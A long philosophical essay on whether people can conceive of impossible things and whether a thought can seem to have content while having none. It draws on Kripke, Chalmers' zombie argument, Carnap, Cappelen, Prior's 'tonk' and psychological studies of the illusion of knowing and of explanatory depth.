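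Berto and Schoonen collect further objections. Christopher Hill thinks it implausible that people are systematically wrong about what they imagine, since introspection normally gives them fairly accurate access to it. Hill may be right, but he assumes the reliability that Leibniz disputed. Crispin Wright has a better objection. If Kripke is right that people are essentially human, nobody could have been a monkey, yet a person can easily imagine being one. I don't identify myself by my appearance, the way I identify water, so it is hard to see what lookalike I could be mistaking for myself.

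Mathematical cases are even harder for Kripke's account. A mathematician who doubts Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem may imagine finding a counterexample, and Berto and Schoonen see no other theorem that the sceptic could be confusing with Fermat's. David Chalmers suggests a possible reply, that people who claim to imagine Goldbach's conjecture being false may be imagining experts *announcing* that it is false. This could happen even if the conjecture is true, because experts make mistakes. The reply plausibly explains a daydream, but it doesn't fit Deuring, who was not reasoning about announcements.

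Stephen Yablo thinks people can conceive impossible things because they are ignorant of relevant facts. For him, to conceive of something is to imagine a world that one takes to make it true, with or without a mental picture. An ancient astronomer who didn't know that the evening star and the morning star are the same planet could imagine one surviving the destruction of the other. We can't, because we know that both are Venus. We can still picture an empty evening sky and a bright object before dawn, but we don't take this to be a scene in which Venus both survives and doesn't.

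Yablo's account explains why the Penrose triangle looks the same after we learn about the angles, even though we stop taking anything we imagine to be a real triangle of that kind. The account also fits the Riemann hypothesis, though less well. A number theorist who on 19 November 2026 took herself to be imagining a world with a stray zero would have stopped two days later, because she had read the news. If so, her report on the 19th partly reflected her ignorance, and she could not have known by introspection how much.

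Peter Kung, whose view Berto and Schoonen largely share, thinks that people really do imagine impossible things. In his view, we build imagined scenes from something like sensory material and label the parts, rather than inspecting a scene as if through a telescope and trying to identify who is in it. If you imagine identical twins, with John on the left and Paul on the right, you could swap them without changing the picture, because you decide who is who. In the same way, you can imagine a figure full of circuits and label it "John". If Kripke is right about what people essentially are, John could not have been a robot, but that doesn't prevent you from attaching the label.

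The Penrose triangle supports Kung's conclusion better than his explanation. Viewers have to take the lines as the edges of one solid object, but after that, most of what they see seems to come from the drawing. Each corner looks possible, and the impossibility comes from combining them. Another well-known figure, a fork with three round prongs at one end and two square ones at the other, suggests a different conclusion. Viewers can make sense of either end, but nobody seems able to take in the whole fork at once. People who say they are imagining it may be imagining one end and then the other, and they can easily mistake this for imagining the whole.

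### Pictures, sentences and labels

Berto and Schoonen turn these observations into a general argument against Hume's maxim. They draw on psychologists such as Allan Paivio, who held that the mind represents things in two ways, by something like pictures and by something like sentences. Pictures represent partly by resemblance, while the link between words and things is arbitrary. Berto and Schoonen then consider what conceiving might be:

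- If it is representing something in a sentence, people can conceive the impossible, because sentences can describe it.
- If it is picturing something by resemblance alone, people can conceive very little. They could picture two people kissing but not two people being second cousins, since that is not something anyone can see.
- If it is picturing something and labelling the parts, people can conceive the impossible by labelling a robot "John".
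- If it is something else again, defenders of Hume need to explain what it is, and psychologists have no well-established theory of it.

The argument about sentences is less damaging than it looks, because putting an impossibility into words is only supposing it, and nobody denies that people can do that. Descartes, who believed in an act of pure understanding, would have chosen something other than pictures or sentences, and Pitt, who thinks that thoughts have a phenomenal character of their own, could do the same. Berto and Schoonen call such a thing "representational magic" until somebody provides a theory of it. That is harsh on Pitt, who has argued for it, but his arguments don't explain how such an experience would rule out the impossible.

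The argument about labels also bears on Leibniz's complaint, because a person who labels a figure "John" uses a sign in place of a full idea of John, much as a geometer uses the word "side". If most imagining needs labels, then people usually still rely on symbols when they imagine something, and a vivid picture may only make those symbols harder to notice.

### Prima facie and ideal conceivability

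Chalmers defends a link between conceivability and possibility, but first distinguishes several meanings of "conceivable". A statement is *negatively* conceivable if reasoning doesn't rule it out, and *positively* conceivable if someone can imagine a situation that makes it true. Each kind can be *prima facie* or *ideal*. A statement is prima facie conceivable for a thinker who finds, after some consideration, that it passes the negative or positive test. It is ideally conceivable if no better reasoning could overturn that result.

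Chalmers uses *modal imagination* to mean having a definite situation in mind and taking it to fit a description. This need not involve pictures, so we can imagine things nobody can see, such as a water molecule or an invisible being that leaves no trace. When we merely suppose something, we have only the description. Modal imagination is *coherent* if we can fill in any further details of the situation without a contradiction appearing. Imagining a Penrose triangle is not coherent, because filling in the angles leads to a contradiction.

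Applied to a zero off the critical line, the four kinds give different answers:

| Kind of conceivability | What it requires | A zero off the line, before the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Prima facie negative | The thinker cannot rule it out by reasoning | Yes |
| Prima facie positive | The thinker can imagine a situation that they take to be coherent and to make it true | Doubtful |
| Ideal negative | No reasoning, however good, could rule it out | No |
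| Ideal positive | No better reasoning could undermine the imagined situation | No |

The word "doubtful" reflects Chalmers' view that we can suppose a complicated, unproved mathematical statement is true, but have no intuition of a world that makes it true. This view lets him keep the link between conceivability and possibility. Mathematicians' inability to refute the stray zero is not a counterexample to that link, because it does not amount to ideal conceivability.

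Chalmers defines ideal conceivability in terms of a justification that no further reasoning could defeat, rather than by what a perfect reasoner would find, because for every possible reasoner there may be a better one. Introspection can't establish ideal conceivability on either definition. By looking inward, a person may be able to tell that they have looked for a contradiction and not found one, but not that nobody, however clever, ever could. For 167 years, nobody who thought about a stray zero had the reasoning that excludes one, which now runs to 17 million lines.

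While conceiving of something, a thinker can at most hope to recognise that it is conceivable in one of Chalmers' prima facie senses, which doesn't guarantee that it is possible. Conceivability in his ideal senses may guarantee possibility, but we can't tell by introspection that we have reached it. This is a problem for Descartes, who wanted a mark that a thinker could recognise at the time, but not for Chalmers, who wants to connect possibility with reason rather than with introspection.

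### Zombies

The philosophical argument that depends most on this distinction is about zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is a creature that is physically identical to a conscious person, atom for atom, but has no conscious experience. It would wince, tell jokes and complain of headaches exactly as the person does. Hardly anyone thinks that zombies exist. Chalmers' argument needs only the claim that they could, and in outline it runs:

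1. Zombies are ideally conceivable.
2. Whatever is ideally conceivable is possible.
3. If zombies are possible, the physical facts don't guarantee consciousness, so consciousness is something over and above them.

His full version adds conditions to handle examples such as water and H₂O, but the dispute about whether we can *conceive* of zombies is mostly about the first step.

One reason to accept that step is that nobody has derived a contradiction from the description of a zombie, and it is hard to see where one would come from. Physics describes how things are arranged and how they behave. Someone who knew the position and behaviour of every H₂O molecule in a lake could work out that the lake was liquid, but it isn't clear what calculation would lead from neurons to the taste of lemon. Kripke's explanation of other illusions, that people confuse a thing with its lookalike, doesn't help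 the opponent much either. A liquid can seem exactly like water without being water, but Kripke pointed out that a state that feels exactly like pain is pain. Someone who seems to imagine a brain like ours without pain therefore can't have confused pain with a lookalike.

Opponents reply that failing to find a contradiction shows only prima facie conceivability. Daniel Dennett thinks that people who claim to conceive of zombies imagine a person and subtract consciousness, without considering in detail everything the brain would still be doing. Kung's account of labels makes the worry more precise. A zombie looks exactly like its conscious twin, so pictures of the two differ only in the label "not conscious", which anyone can attach, just as anyone can label a robot "John".

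Chalmers would say that conceiving of a zombie is more than labelling a picture, because we know from our own case what the zombie is supposed to lack. That helps explain why the description means something to us, but it doesn't show that the physical facts leave open whether consciousness is present. People also seem able to conceive of what Keith Frankish calls *anti-zombies*, physical duplicates of us whose consciousness is entirely physical. He argues that if these are possible, then our own consciousness is physical and zombies are impossible. So if Chalmers is right that ideal conceivability guarantees possibility, zombies and anti-zombies can't both be ideally conceivable. Yet both seem conceivable at first, much like Goldbach's conjecture and its negation.

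A defender of zombies can argue that the two cases differ, for instance because we positively conceive of zombies but merely fail to rule out anti-zombies. Chalmers might also say that mathematicians have always expected a proof one way or the other, whereas opponents of zombies have no idea what the hidden contradiction would be. But mathematicians don't know what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would look like either. Philosophers on both sides understand the description of a zombie well enough to have argued about it for decades, but examining their own thoughts can't settle whether it is coherent.

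### A dilemma for introspection

Between 1893 and Russell's letter, Frege either conceived of a set for every condition or only seemed to. If he did conceive of it, he may have known by introspection what he was thinking about, but not that the thought was incoherent. If he didn't, because ideas of impossible things don't exist, then he lacked an idea for nine years and did not discover this by introspection. Neither option helps Descartes, unless Frege's perception was unclear in a way he could have detected at the time.

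The evidence favours the view that Frege had the impossible thing in mind, at least in the sense of understanding its description. He followed Russell's derivation because he knew what the law meant, and Deuring drew true conclusions from a false assumption because he knew what he was assuming. The same may not hold for an impossible fork that nobody can take in at once. But if we can understand descriptions of impossible things, a hidden contradiction does not prove that the thinker had only words. To show that introspection can miss a complete absence of thought, Leibniz's defenders would need a case in which someone seemed to be thinking something but the words expressed nothing, possible or impossible.

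## Whether a thought can seem to have content and have none

Frege's law was contradictory, but it had content. Frege could explain what it meant, Russell could disagree with it, and its negation is true. A mental event with no content could not be false, nobody could disagree with it, and it would have no negation. If the person having such an event takes it for a thought, philosophers call it an *illusion of thought*, a phrase from Gareth Evans's work.

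A person can also be wrong about *which* thought they are having. On Kripke's account, people who say they are imagining a particular lectern made of ice are really imagining a different lectern. In *Thought Without Illusion*, Aasen distinguishes this mistake from the more radical one of seeming to have a thought while thinking nothing.

Descartes imagined a demon who deceived him about the whole physical world, but he took it for granted that he meant something by his own words. In *Do Philosophers Talk Nonsense?*, Dearden discusses whether the demon could cause a more radical mistake, making him think he meant something when he meant nothing. Anthony Kenny thought Descartes should have asked this question.

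### Carnap's charge against metaphysics

In 1932 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued that many of his colleagues had thoughts that only seemed to have content. He belonged to the logical positivists, who wanted philosophy to be as clear and testable as science. He was criticizing metaphysicians, who wrote about such things as "the Absolute" and "the thing in itself". He thought they had asserted nothing about the Absolute, true or false, because the words had no meaning.

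Carnap used an invented word, "teavy", to illustrate his claim that a word can seem to have meaning when it has none. Suppose a man tells us that some things are teavy and others are not. We ask how to tell which are which, and he answers that teaviness has no observable signs. Carnap concluded that the word is empty. The man may insist that he means something by it, but Carnap thought we would learn from this only that he associates images and feelings with the word.

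Carnap's reason was the verification theory of meaning, which holds that the meaning of a sentence is the method for checking whether it is true. Few philosophers accept this theory now. One difficulty is that we usually have to understand a sentence before we can tell whether anyone could check it. Dearden's example is Norman Malcolm, who argued that nobody could verify that a sleeping person was having experiences, so it was meaningless to call dreams experiences during sleep. Dearden observes that Malcolm must have understood the claim to see that it would be so hard to verify. The objection does not show that "teavy" has a meaning, because the man has given us nothing to understand.

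Carnap expected even readers who agreed with him to have a "painful feeling of strangeness" at the idea that so many eminent people had devoted themselves to sentences that expressed nothing. He answered that metaphysicians want to express an attitude to life but do it badly, unlike musicians, who do it well. This might explain why someone writes metaphysics, but it hardly explains how a reader seems to find a definite, complicated meaning in a long sentence. Dearden points out that a feeling such as awe at the universe is too simple to account for that apparent meaning.

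### Thoughts that need an object

Evans and John McDowell had a different reason for believing in illusions of thought. Some thoughts, such as "that tiger has stripes", are about a particular thing that the thinker singles out by perceiving it. According to Macdonald's *Self-Knowledge and Inner Space* (2006), McDowell holds that a person can have this thought only if the tiger exists. Someone who hallucinates a tiger may seem to herself to be having such a thought, but she isn't, because there is no tiger for it to be about.

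McDowell does not think that someone who seems to see a striped tiger is wrong about how things *seem* to her. But she could seem to see one either because she is seeing one or because it only appears that she is. A zookeeper who can see that the cage is empty knows which it is and she does not, so in this respect the zookeeper knows more about her mind than she does.

Many philosophers would say that she is thinking something, perhaps that there is a tiger in front of her and that it has stripes. That thought is meaningful and false, and she can have it whether or not the tiger exists. Aasen suggests instead that she is thinking about an object that exists partly because her mind is directed at it. The first explanation seems simpler because it doesn't need an extra object. Evans and McDowell could accept that she has the descriptive thought and still say that she lacks the thought she believes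 she is having.

Even if they are right, we learn little about understanding from the hallucination. The woman knows what tigers and stripes are, and would have had the thought if a tiger had been there. Introspection fails her because it can't reveal whether the cage is empty, just as it couldn't reveal to Leibniz's contemporaries whether motion has a top speed.

### Believing that one had a thought

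Cappelen (2013), in *Nonsense and Illusions of Thought*, defends a more general version of Carnap's charge that doesn't rely on the verification theory. He separates three failures that Carnap conflated: a sentence may have no content, a speaker may fail to say anything with it, and a thinker may fail to think anything. For example, a speaker can have a thought but choose words that don't express it. Cappelen focuses on cases where all three failures occur at once, and he considers three reasons for thinking such cases are impossible.

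One difficulty is that an illusion of thought seems to require a false belief, and it is hard to say what that belief would be. Suppose that "the Moon is teavy" has no content, but a man thinks he has just had a thought that he would put in those words. One candidate for his false belief is "I was thinking that the Moon is teavy". But this sentence contains the meaningless one, so it seems to be meaningless too, and therefore not false.

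Cappelen replies that the false belief could be "*That* was a thought", where "that" picks out the mental event the man has just had. A birdwatcher who points at a wooden decoy and thinks "that is a duck" makes a similar mistake. Each belief is meaningful because "that" picks something out, and false because the thing is not what the person takes it to be. Cappelen adds that an illusion may not need a false belief. Macbeth can seem to see a dagger without believing one is there.

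This answers the objection, but the two illusions still differ. We can say what Macbeth seems to see, but if the man's words mean nothing, we can't say what he seems to think. Dearden does not consider this a refutation, since he allows that other thoughts, which do have content, might mislead a person into believing that they mean something by their words. But he thinks anyone who believes in these illusions should explain what the misleading thoughts are, and that nobody has done so in enough detail.

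### Acting on an empty thought

Åsa Wikforss and Gabriel Segal raise a different problem, which is that people supposedly under an illusion of thought seem to reason with the thought and act on it. Segal argues that much human activity makes psychological sense only if we credit people with concepts of things that don't exist, such as ghosts and the ether, the substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley built an instrument to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. If they had no thoughts about the ether, it is hard to see why they built it.

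Cappelen answers that when there is only an illusion of thought, there is also only an illusion of reasoning. He finds this unsurprising, since people are often wrong about why they act. We can still explain what they do by their beliefs about the event they mistook for a thought. A philosopher might write down a meaningless sentence because he believes that event was a thought, wants to share it, and believes the sentence expresses it.

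This explains why the philosopher writes the sentence, but it would not explain the design of Michelson and Morley's instrument. They sent light along two arms at right angles and looked for a difference between the paths. The belief "that was a thought" would have been the same whatever they seemed to be thinking, so it can't explain why they chose this design. Cappelen could appeal to their other thoughts, since he holds that genuine thoughts always accompany an illusion. The physicists believed that light was a wave, that a wave needs something to travel through, and that the Earth was moving through whatever carried light. These beliefs explain the design, but they also look like most of what the physicists meant by "ether", which suggests that the word had content although there was no ether.

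Segal's argument is therefore strong for words like "ether" and "ghost" but much weaker for "teavy". Nobody could build an instrument to detect teaviness, and the man in Carnap's example can only use the word in sentences.

### Reasoning with nonsense

A harder question for Cappelen is why some reasoning with nonsense seems better than other reasoning. In *Nonsense*, Oza discusses the sentence "Goodness is hexagonal". Someone who thinks this makes sense will infer that something is hexagonal, but not that something is square. If the sentence has no content, nothing follows from it, yet people seem to reason from it correctly or incorrectly.

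Philosophers such as A. W. Moore and Cora Diamond have held that words do not have their usual meanings in a meaningless sentence. On this view, "hexagonal" in "Goodness is hexagonal" means no more than a nonsense syllable, so it is hard to explain why some inferences from the sentence seem right and others wrong. Oza thinks the words keep their usual meanings but do not combine to express a thought. A reader recognises the form "*a* is hexagonal" and knows that any thought of this form implies that something is hexagonal. In the same way, someone who has no idea what physicists mean by "Space is curved" can infer from it that something is curved.

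Oza compares such a reader to a child pretending to rob a bank, using newspapers as money. If the child runs off with an armful of newspapers, in the game the robber gets away with the cash. Similarly, the reader treats the sentence as though it expressed a thought and works out what would follow. Unlike the child, the reader need not know that they are pretending, as long as they take the sentence's meaning for granted.

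Some philosophers say that "Goodness is hexagonal" is false rather than meaningless, because goodness has no shape. Oza's account does not depend on this example, and would apply to any meaningless sentence with a recognisable form. It also helps to explain why nonsense might feel like sense, since the reader still recognises words, follows grammar and draws inferences. Bourget's student Sue grasped a claim about supervenience largely by experiencing its logical structure, and a person could have much the same experience with a sentence that expresses nothing.

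The account is also a problem for the inferential theory of grasp, because drawing a few suitable inferences does not show that someone has a thought. A better test is to ask what the world would have to be like for goodness to be hexagonal. Oza thinks we have no idea. People can ask themselves this question, and they will learn more from trying to answer it than from asking whether the sentence feels meaningful.

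### What gives words their content

The remaining objection Cappelen considers is that without the verification theory there is no reason to believe in illusions of thought. He replies that Carnap's argument needs only the assumptions that certain facts give words their content and that speakers can be wrong about whether those facts hold. The verification theory is one account of those facts, but Cappelen thinks its modern rivals leave just as much room for error.

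Some philosophers believe that a word gets its meaning from how people use it. Cappelen points out that people can be wrong about how they are disposed to use a word, and about whether they use it in a way that gives it meaning. After all, we have dispositions to use even "blahbedy", if only as an example of a meaningless word. David Lewis thought that a word's meaning depends on a community's conventions and on whether there is a sufficiently natural thing or property for the word to pick out, and speakers can be wrong about these too.

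Cappelen himself favours externalism, the view that people's surroundings help determine what they are thinking. Hilary Putnam supported it with the example of a planet that has a lookalike liquid in place of water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) gives the more ordinary example of "chicory" and "endive", which British and American speakers use the opposite way round. An American and a Briton who can't tell the two plants apart may have the same picture in mind when they say "chicory", yet refer to different plants.

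If surroundings can change what a word is about, perhaps they can also leave it about nothing. The same encyclopedia describes Dry Earth, where people see holograms of water but have never encountered real water. Some philosophers would say these people still have a concept, perhaps of a clear liquid that fills lakes. Philosophers who think "water" does not stand for any such description find it harder to say what these people are thinking.

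Cappelen also looks for examples in real languages. Europeans first used "turkey" for the guinea fowl, which reached them through Turkey, and later for the American bird now called that. In between, they mixed up information about the two birds. Evans thought the word referred to neither bird in this period and that people who used it had illusions of thought. But it is hard to believe that a cook who complained the turkey was dry was thinking nothing. It seems more natural to say the word was indefinite and could apply to either bird. Cappelen doubts this, though he admits that where indefiniteness ends and nonsense begins depends on disputed theories.

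François Recanati, a former student of the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, offers a better example. He thinks that Lacan's followers use some of his terms to mean whatever Lacan meant by them, and that Lacan meant nothing. If so, the followers have written books and papers trusting that somebody else can supply the meaning. Leibniz's geometer similarly trusts his own memory for the meaning of "side", but he could try to recall it, whereas a follower of Lacan has nothing to recall. Introspection could not reveal to the follower that Lacan had nothing in mind either. Cappelen warns that the example depends on facts about Lacan that may be impossible to establish.

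Cappelen suspects that philosophers' own use of "intuitive" is similarly defective. He suggests that a philosopher who says "It is intuitive that there are mountains in Switzerland" may be expressing nothing, though they will probably have many genuine thoughts about Switzerland while saying it. In his view, failing to express a thought is "just like" expressing one from the inside.

Cappelen's survey of theories supports a weaker claim. If people can be wrong about what gives their words content, they can be wrong about whether the words have any, but this doesn't show that they often are, or that they can't know when their words do have content. People can recognise a tiger without knowing the biology that makes it one, and they might know that they are thinking without knowing what makes it possible. Cappelen also leaves out Pitt's theory that a thought gets its content from its phenomenal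 character. If Pitt is right, an event with exactly the same character as a thought must have the same content. But Pitt accepts that people can have false beliefs about how their conscious states appear to them, so his theory doesn't make them infallible.

### Tonk

Lacan's terms and "intuitive" have complicated histories, so it helps to have an example in which all the relevant facts are known. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented one to attack the idea that rules of inference are enough to give a logical word its meaning. This idea is plausible for "and". If you know that you may infer "A and B" from A together with B, and may infer either of them from "A and B", you seem to know all there is to know about the word. Prior's word was "tonk", and it has two rules:

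- From A, infer "A tonk B", whatever B is.
- From "A tonk B", infer B.

The first rule resembles a rule for "or", and the second resembles a rule for "and". Anyone who accepts both can argue as follows:

1. Snow is white.
2. So snow is white tonk the Moon is made of cheese.
3. So the Moon is made of cheese.

Since B can be any sentence, a person who starts from one sentence could use the same two steps to prove any other, including that the Moon is *not* made of cheese.

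The rules fail because no meaning for "tonk" could make both of them reliable. If A is true and B is false, "A tonk B" must be true by the first rule, because it follows from A, and false by the second, because B follows from it.

A student could learn these rules in a minute and never misapply them. If understanding a logical word is only the ability to follow its rules, she understands "tonk". But we can't say what she would be thinking if she thought "snow is white tonk grass is green". She has genuine thoughts about which sentences she may write after which others, but the sentence seems to express no further thought. Until she puts the two rules together, she might sincerely say that she understands "tonk".

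One could object that she has an incoherent concept rather than none, as Frege arguably did. But Frege's law required every condition to pick out a set, whereas nobody can say what "snow is white tonk grass is green" requires of snow and grass. Roy Cook showed in 2005 that "tonk" can have a consistent meaning in a logic that does not always allow inferences to be chained together, so that step 3 need not follow from step 1. That meaning depends on changing how we reason with the word, and the student had no such logic in mind.

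Nuel Belnap replied to Prior in 1962 that rules can define a new word only if they fit the reasoning we already accept. Adding them must not let us prove anything new that we could have stated without the word. The rules for "and" pass this test, while "tonk" lets us prove that the Moon is made of cheese. Leibniz had asked for much the same thing when he wanted a definition proved free from contradiction before anyone relied on it. The student can carry out Belnap's test in her head, but by drawing inferences, not by examining how "tonk" seems to her.

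### Judgements that make themselves true

Tyler Burge, himself an externalist, has given the most influential reason for thinking that people can't be mistaken about their current thoughts. He considers judgements such as "I am thinking, with this very thought, that writing requires concentration". The lecture notes *Burge on ‘basic self-knowledge’* (2004) explain that he calls these judgements self-verifying because making one is enough to make it true. A person can't judge that they are thinking that writing requires concentration without having that thought.

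The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments* illustrates this with an analogy to writing. Nobody can write "I am thinking that water is wet" without writing "water is wet". Externalists rely on this point when they say that people can know what they are thinking without investigating their surroundings.

This does not help if there may be no content. Anyone who writes "I am thinking that the Moon is teavy" also writes "the Moon is teavy", but copying a meaningless sentence into a longer one does not give it a meaning. The longer sentence is also meaningless, so it is not a true report. Burge's argument shows that if a person is thinking something, a judgement of this kind will report it correctly, but it gives them no way to check that they are thinking something. Cappelen can therefore accept the argument, and he says that his view leaves room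 for privileged knowledge of the thoughts we do have.

The judgement "I am thinking" is more secure than "I am thinking that the Moon is teavy". As Descartes saw, anyone who judges that they are thinking is thinking at least that. But this judgement would be true even if their mind had been empty until then, so it can't show that the sentence they spoke a moment ago expressed anything.

Paul Boghossian pointed out further limits. Judging that you believe or want something, or that you are afraid, does not make it so, and neither does judging now that you had a certain thought yesterday. Judging that you understand what a chiliagon is does not make it so either. If understanding is an ability, you cannot acquire it by judging that you have it.

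Oza asks whether anyone can ever be certain of having a thought. A person cannot easily doubt that any of their thoughts have content, because if none do, the doubt has no content either. But this does not show that any particular thought has content. Someone can sensibly wonder whether they mean anything by "the Absolute" while trusting that they mean something by "wonder".

### The search for a clear example

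Keller and Keller (2021), in *Saying Nothing and Thinking Nothing*, argue that illusions of thought occur, and they answer several arguments to the contrary. They think philosophers easily lapse into nonsense, though usually not into gibberish. Philosophical nonsense tends to seem to make sense, and an illusion of thought sometimes accompanies it.

Dearden objects that nobody has found an uncontroversial example of a thought that only seems to have content. We can show that someone has added a column of numbers wrongly before we know why, but to show that someone is under an illusion of thought, we first have to rule out that they meant something we failed to understand. Their sincere report is evidence that they did, and anyone who dismisses it needs a good reason.

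The most everyday example Dearden considers is a person on drugs who writes down a profound insight and finds the next day that it is gibberish. He suggests the person may have meant something and forgotten it, though he admits this sounds contrived. Descartes could reply that an intoxicated mind is not attentive. The student of "tonk" is attentive, but she is learning an invented word, and two lines of reasoning would show her that something is wrong. Experimenters can give attentive people sentences that only seem to make sense, but a reader who accepts one may have found a meaning in it that nobody intended.

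## How well people judge their own understanding

Psychologists have tested how well people judge their own understanding by asking them to rate it and then checking what they can do. These experiments can show how often attentive people say they understand something after missing what is wrong with it, but not whether somebody has an idea in Descartes' or Leibniz's sense.

### Contradictions that readers miss

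Leibniz thought that people could use a phrase for years without noticing a contradiction in it. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, looked for the same kind of mistake in people reading ordinary prose. They first gave 24 readers a 1,600-word introduction to the psychology of perception. A highlighted passage near the end contradicted what the earlier parts implied, but 92% of the readers were fairly or very certain that they understood it.

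A second study tested whether some readers had been too embarrassed to admit that they were confused. The researchers told readers that some versions of the text were hard to follow, and interviewed them afterwards. This time 95% were confident about the contradictory passage, and nobody said in the interview that they had noticed the contradiction and kept quiet. Only 47% had been confident about a passage in the middle of the text, so many readers may not have known enough to find the contradiction, but then they had little reason to be confident about the later passage.

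The main experiment made the contradictions much easier to find. The researchers put them in the last two sentences of each text, told 94 psychology students to search for them, and went through two examples beforehand. One text about England after the Black Death said that landlords had far fewer serfs to work for them, and then that the serfs won their freedom because their numbers had grown and demand for their work had fallen. Students had an "illusion of knowing" if they missed the contradiction and still rated their understanding at 3 or 4 out of 4.

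| Length of text | Contradiction worded as something already mentioned | Contradiction worded as something new |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 6% had the illusion | 15% |
| Three paragraphs | 23% | 51% |

The wording of a contradiction affected whether readers noticed it, because it affected whether they looked back. One text said that voters' opinions were changing erratically. If the next sentence mentioned "this stability", the word "this" made readers look back for the stability, and they found the opposite. If the sentence instead ended with "thus stabilizing political opinions", many readers simply added the claim to what they had read.

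Students who read three paragraphs do not seem to have required stronger evidence before reporting a contradiction. When the last two sentences of a text were consistent, these students wrongly reported a contradiction there slightly more often than the others did (19% against 15%).

The students' ratings carried some information about who had understood. Over the whole experiment, students were confident in 80% of the cases in which they found the contradiction and in 68% of the cases in which they missed it. The gap was smaller in the hardest condition, where the figures were 89% and 83%. A student who relied on the ratings would therefore have had little warning that they had misunderstood.

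Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers do not monitor their understanding, but assume that they understand until something stops them, such as an unfamiliar technical term. Bacon and Oliveri similarly said that people take a well-formed phrase to describe something possible unless they have a reason not to. "The fastest motion" contains no unfamiliar words, so on this account readers would assume that they understand it.

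Children make the same mistake. Ellen Markman found, in *Realizing That You Don't Understand* (1979), that even 12-year-olds called many essays with obvious inconsistencies comprehensible. The children could remember the relevant information and draw the necessary inferences.

These results support Leibniz's observation about contradictions better than his claim about missing ideas. A student who missed the contradiction about the serfs probably understood both sentences but never compared them. Like Frege, the student had thoughts that could not all be true. Anyone could find the contradiction by reading the two sentences together, without examining their own state of mind.

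### Sentences that only seem to make sense

A better test of whether people notice missing content would use a sentence with no content. A good candidate from linguistics is "More people have been to Russia than I have." Many people accept it when they first hear it, and some need a while to see what is wrong.

1. "More people have been to Russia than..." compares two numbers of people. The first is the number who have been to Russia.
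2. The rest of the sentence has to supply the second number. "Than have been to Iceland" does this, and so does "than I expected".
3. "Than I have" is short for "than I have been to Russia". It is about one person, the speaker, and has no place for a number of people.
4. So the sentence starts a comparison but gives us nothing to compare the first number with.

We can make the sentence meaningful by changing it to "People have been to Russia more often than I have", which compares numbers of visits, or to "I'm not the only person who has been to Russia", which doesn't compare numbers, but the original means neither of these.

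Alexis Wellwood and colleagues (2018) asked people to rate the acceptability of sentences like this. Participants generally rated them below ordinary comparisons, but gave higher ratings to those about something a person can do repeatedly, such as visiting a country, than to those about something people normally do once. This suggests that many readers count visits instead of people. If so, these readers do have a thought, but they wrongly believe that the sentence expresses it.

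So the example shows that people can accept a sentence without being able to say what it means, but it doesn't prove that anyone has an illusion of thought. Competent speakers immediately notice what is wrong with Oliveri's "greenly fastly blue", but they often miss the fault in the Russia sentence until somebody asks them to rephrase it.

Readers of another well-known sentence have a clear thought, but it is the opposite of what the sentence means. Peter Wason and Shuli Reich (1979) discussed "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which nearly everyone takes to mean that we should attend to every head injury, however trivial. But the sentence has the same form as "No missile is too small to be banned", which means that we should ban every missile, however small. It therefore means that we should *ignore* every head injury, however trivial. Readers know what a sensible person would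 say about head injuries and assume that this is what the sentence means.

Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson (1981) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that Noah built the ark. Hardly anyone is fooled if the question is about Richard Nixon. People seem to check only that a name roughly fits, and Moses, like Noah, is an old man in the Bible who had dealings with God and is associated with water. They are using the name much as Leibniz's geometer used "side", without thinking about what it stands for.

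Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2015) went further and used sentences that nobody had intended to mean anything. They took ten statements, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", from websites that randomly combine fashionable words into grammatical sentences, and asked 280 students to rate how profound each one was. On a scale from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"), the average rating was 2.6, and about a quarter of the students gave an average rating of 3 or more.

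These ratings are weaker evidence than they may seem, because people can find a sentence profound without thinking they understand it. Some may even find it profound because they don't understand it. A student might also have read the example as saying that the world seems less overwhelming to a person at peace, which is vague but not empty. To test how well the students judged their own understanding, the researchers would have had to ask them whether they understood each statement and then to explain it.

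### Explaining how a zip works

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) did ask people for explanations, though of devices and natural phenomena instead of sentences. They called what they found the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 things work, including zips and can openers. Then, for four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

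When participants rated their understanding again after trying to explain, their ratings fell. Somebody who uses zips every day may discover after a sentence or two that they don't know what the slider does to the teeth. Participants overestimated their knowledge more for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely reason is that people can check in a second whether they know a capital by trying to name it, but can't run through a mechanism nearly so fast.

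The basic finding has held up well. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three studies with 607 participants in total. They preregistered the studies, publishing their plans before collecting the data.

It is less clear why the ratings fall. At least part of the drop must come from people learning that they generally know less about such things than they thought. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found in three preregistered experiments that people who had explained how a zip works also lowered their ratings for how snow forms. Explaining a zip could not have shown them a gap in their knowledge of snow. The obvious explanation, that people notice the gaps in their knowledge when they try to explain, therefore cannot account for the whole drop, though the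 Waterloo thesis *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (2024) also mentions it.

According to *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, people who lost confidence in their understanding after giving an explanation had regained some of that confidence a week later, and lost it again when they had to give another explanation.

Some of the drop may also come from a change in what people think they are rating. "How does Bluetooth work?" can be a question about short-range radio waves or about connecting a phone to a speaker. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests that people often answer the easier question of how to use a device when researchers mean the harder question of how its parts work. Someone who rates their understanding of a can opener 6 out of 7 because they can use it hasn't misjudged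 their understanding. They may later lower the rating to 3 because they have learned what the researchers meant. Rozenblit and Keil's training with the scale should have reduced this confusion, but probably didn't remove it.

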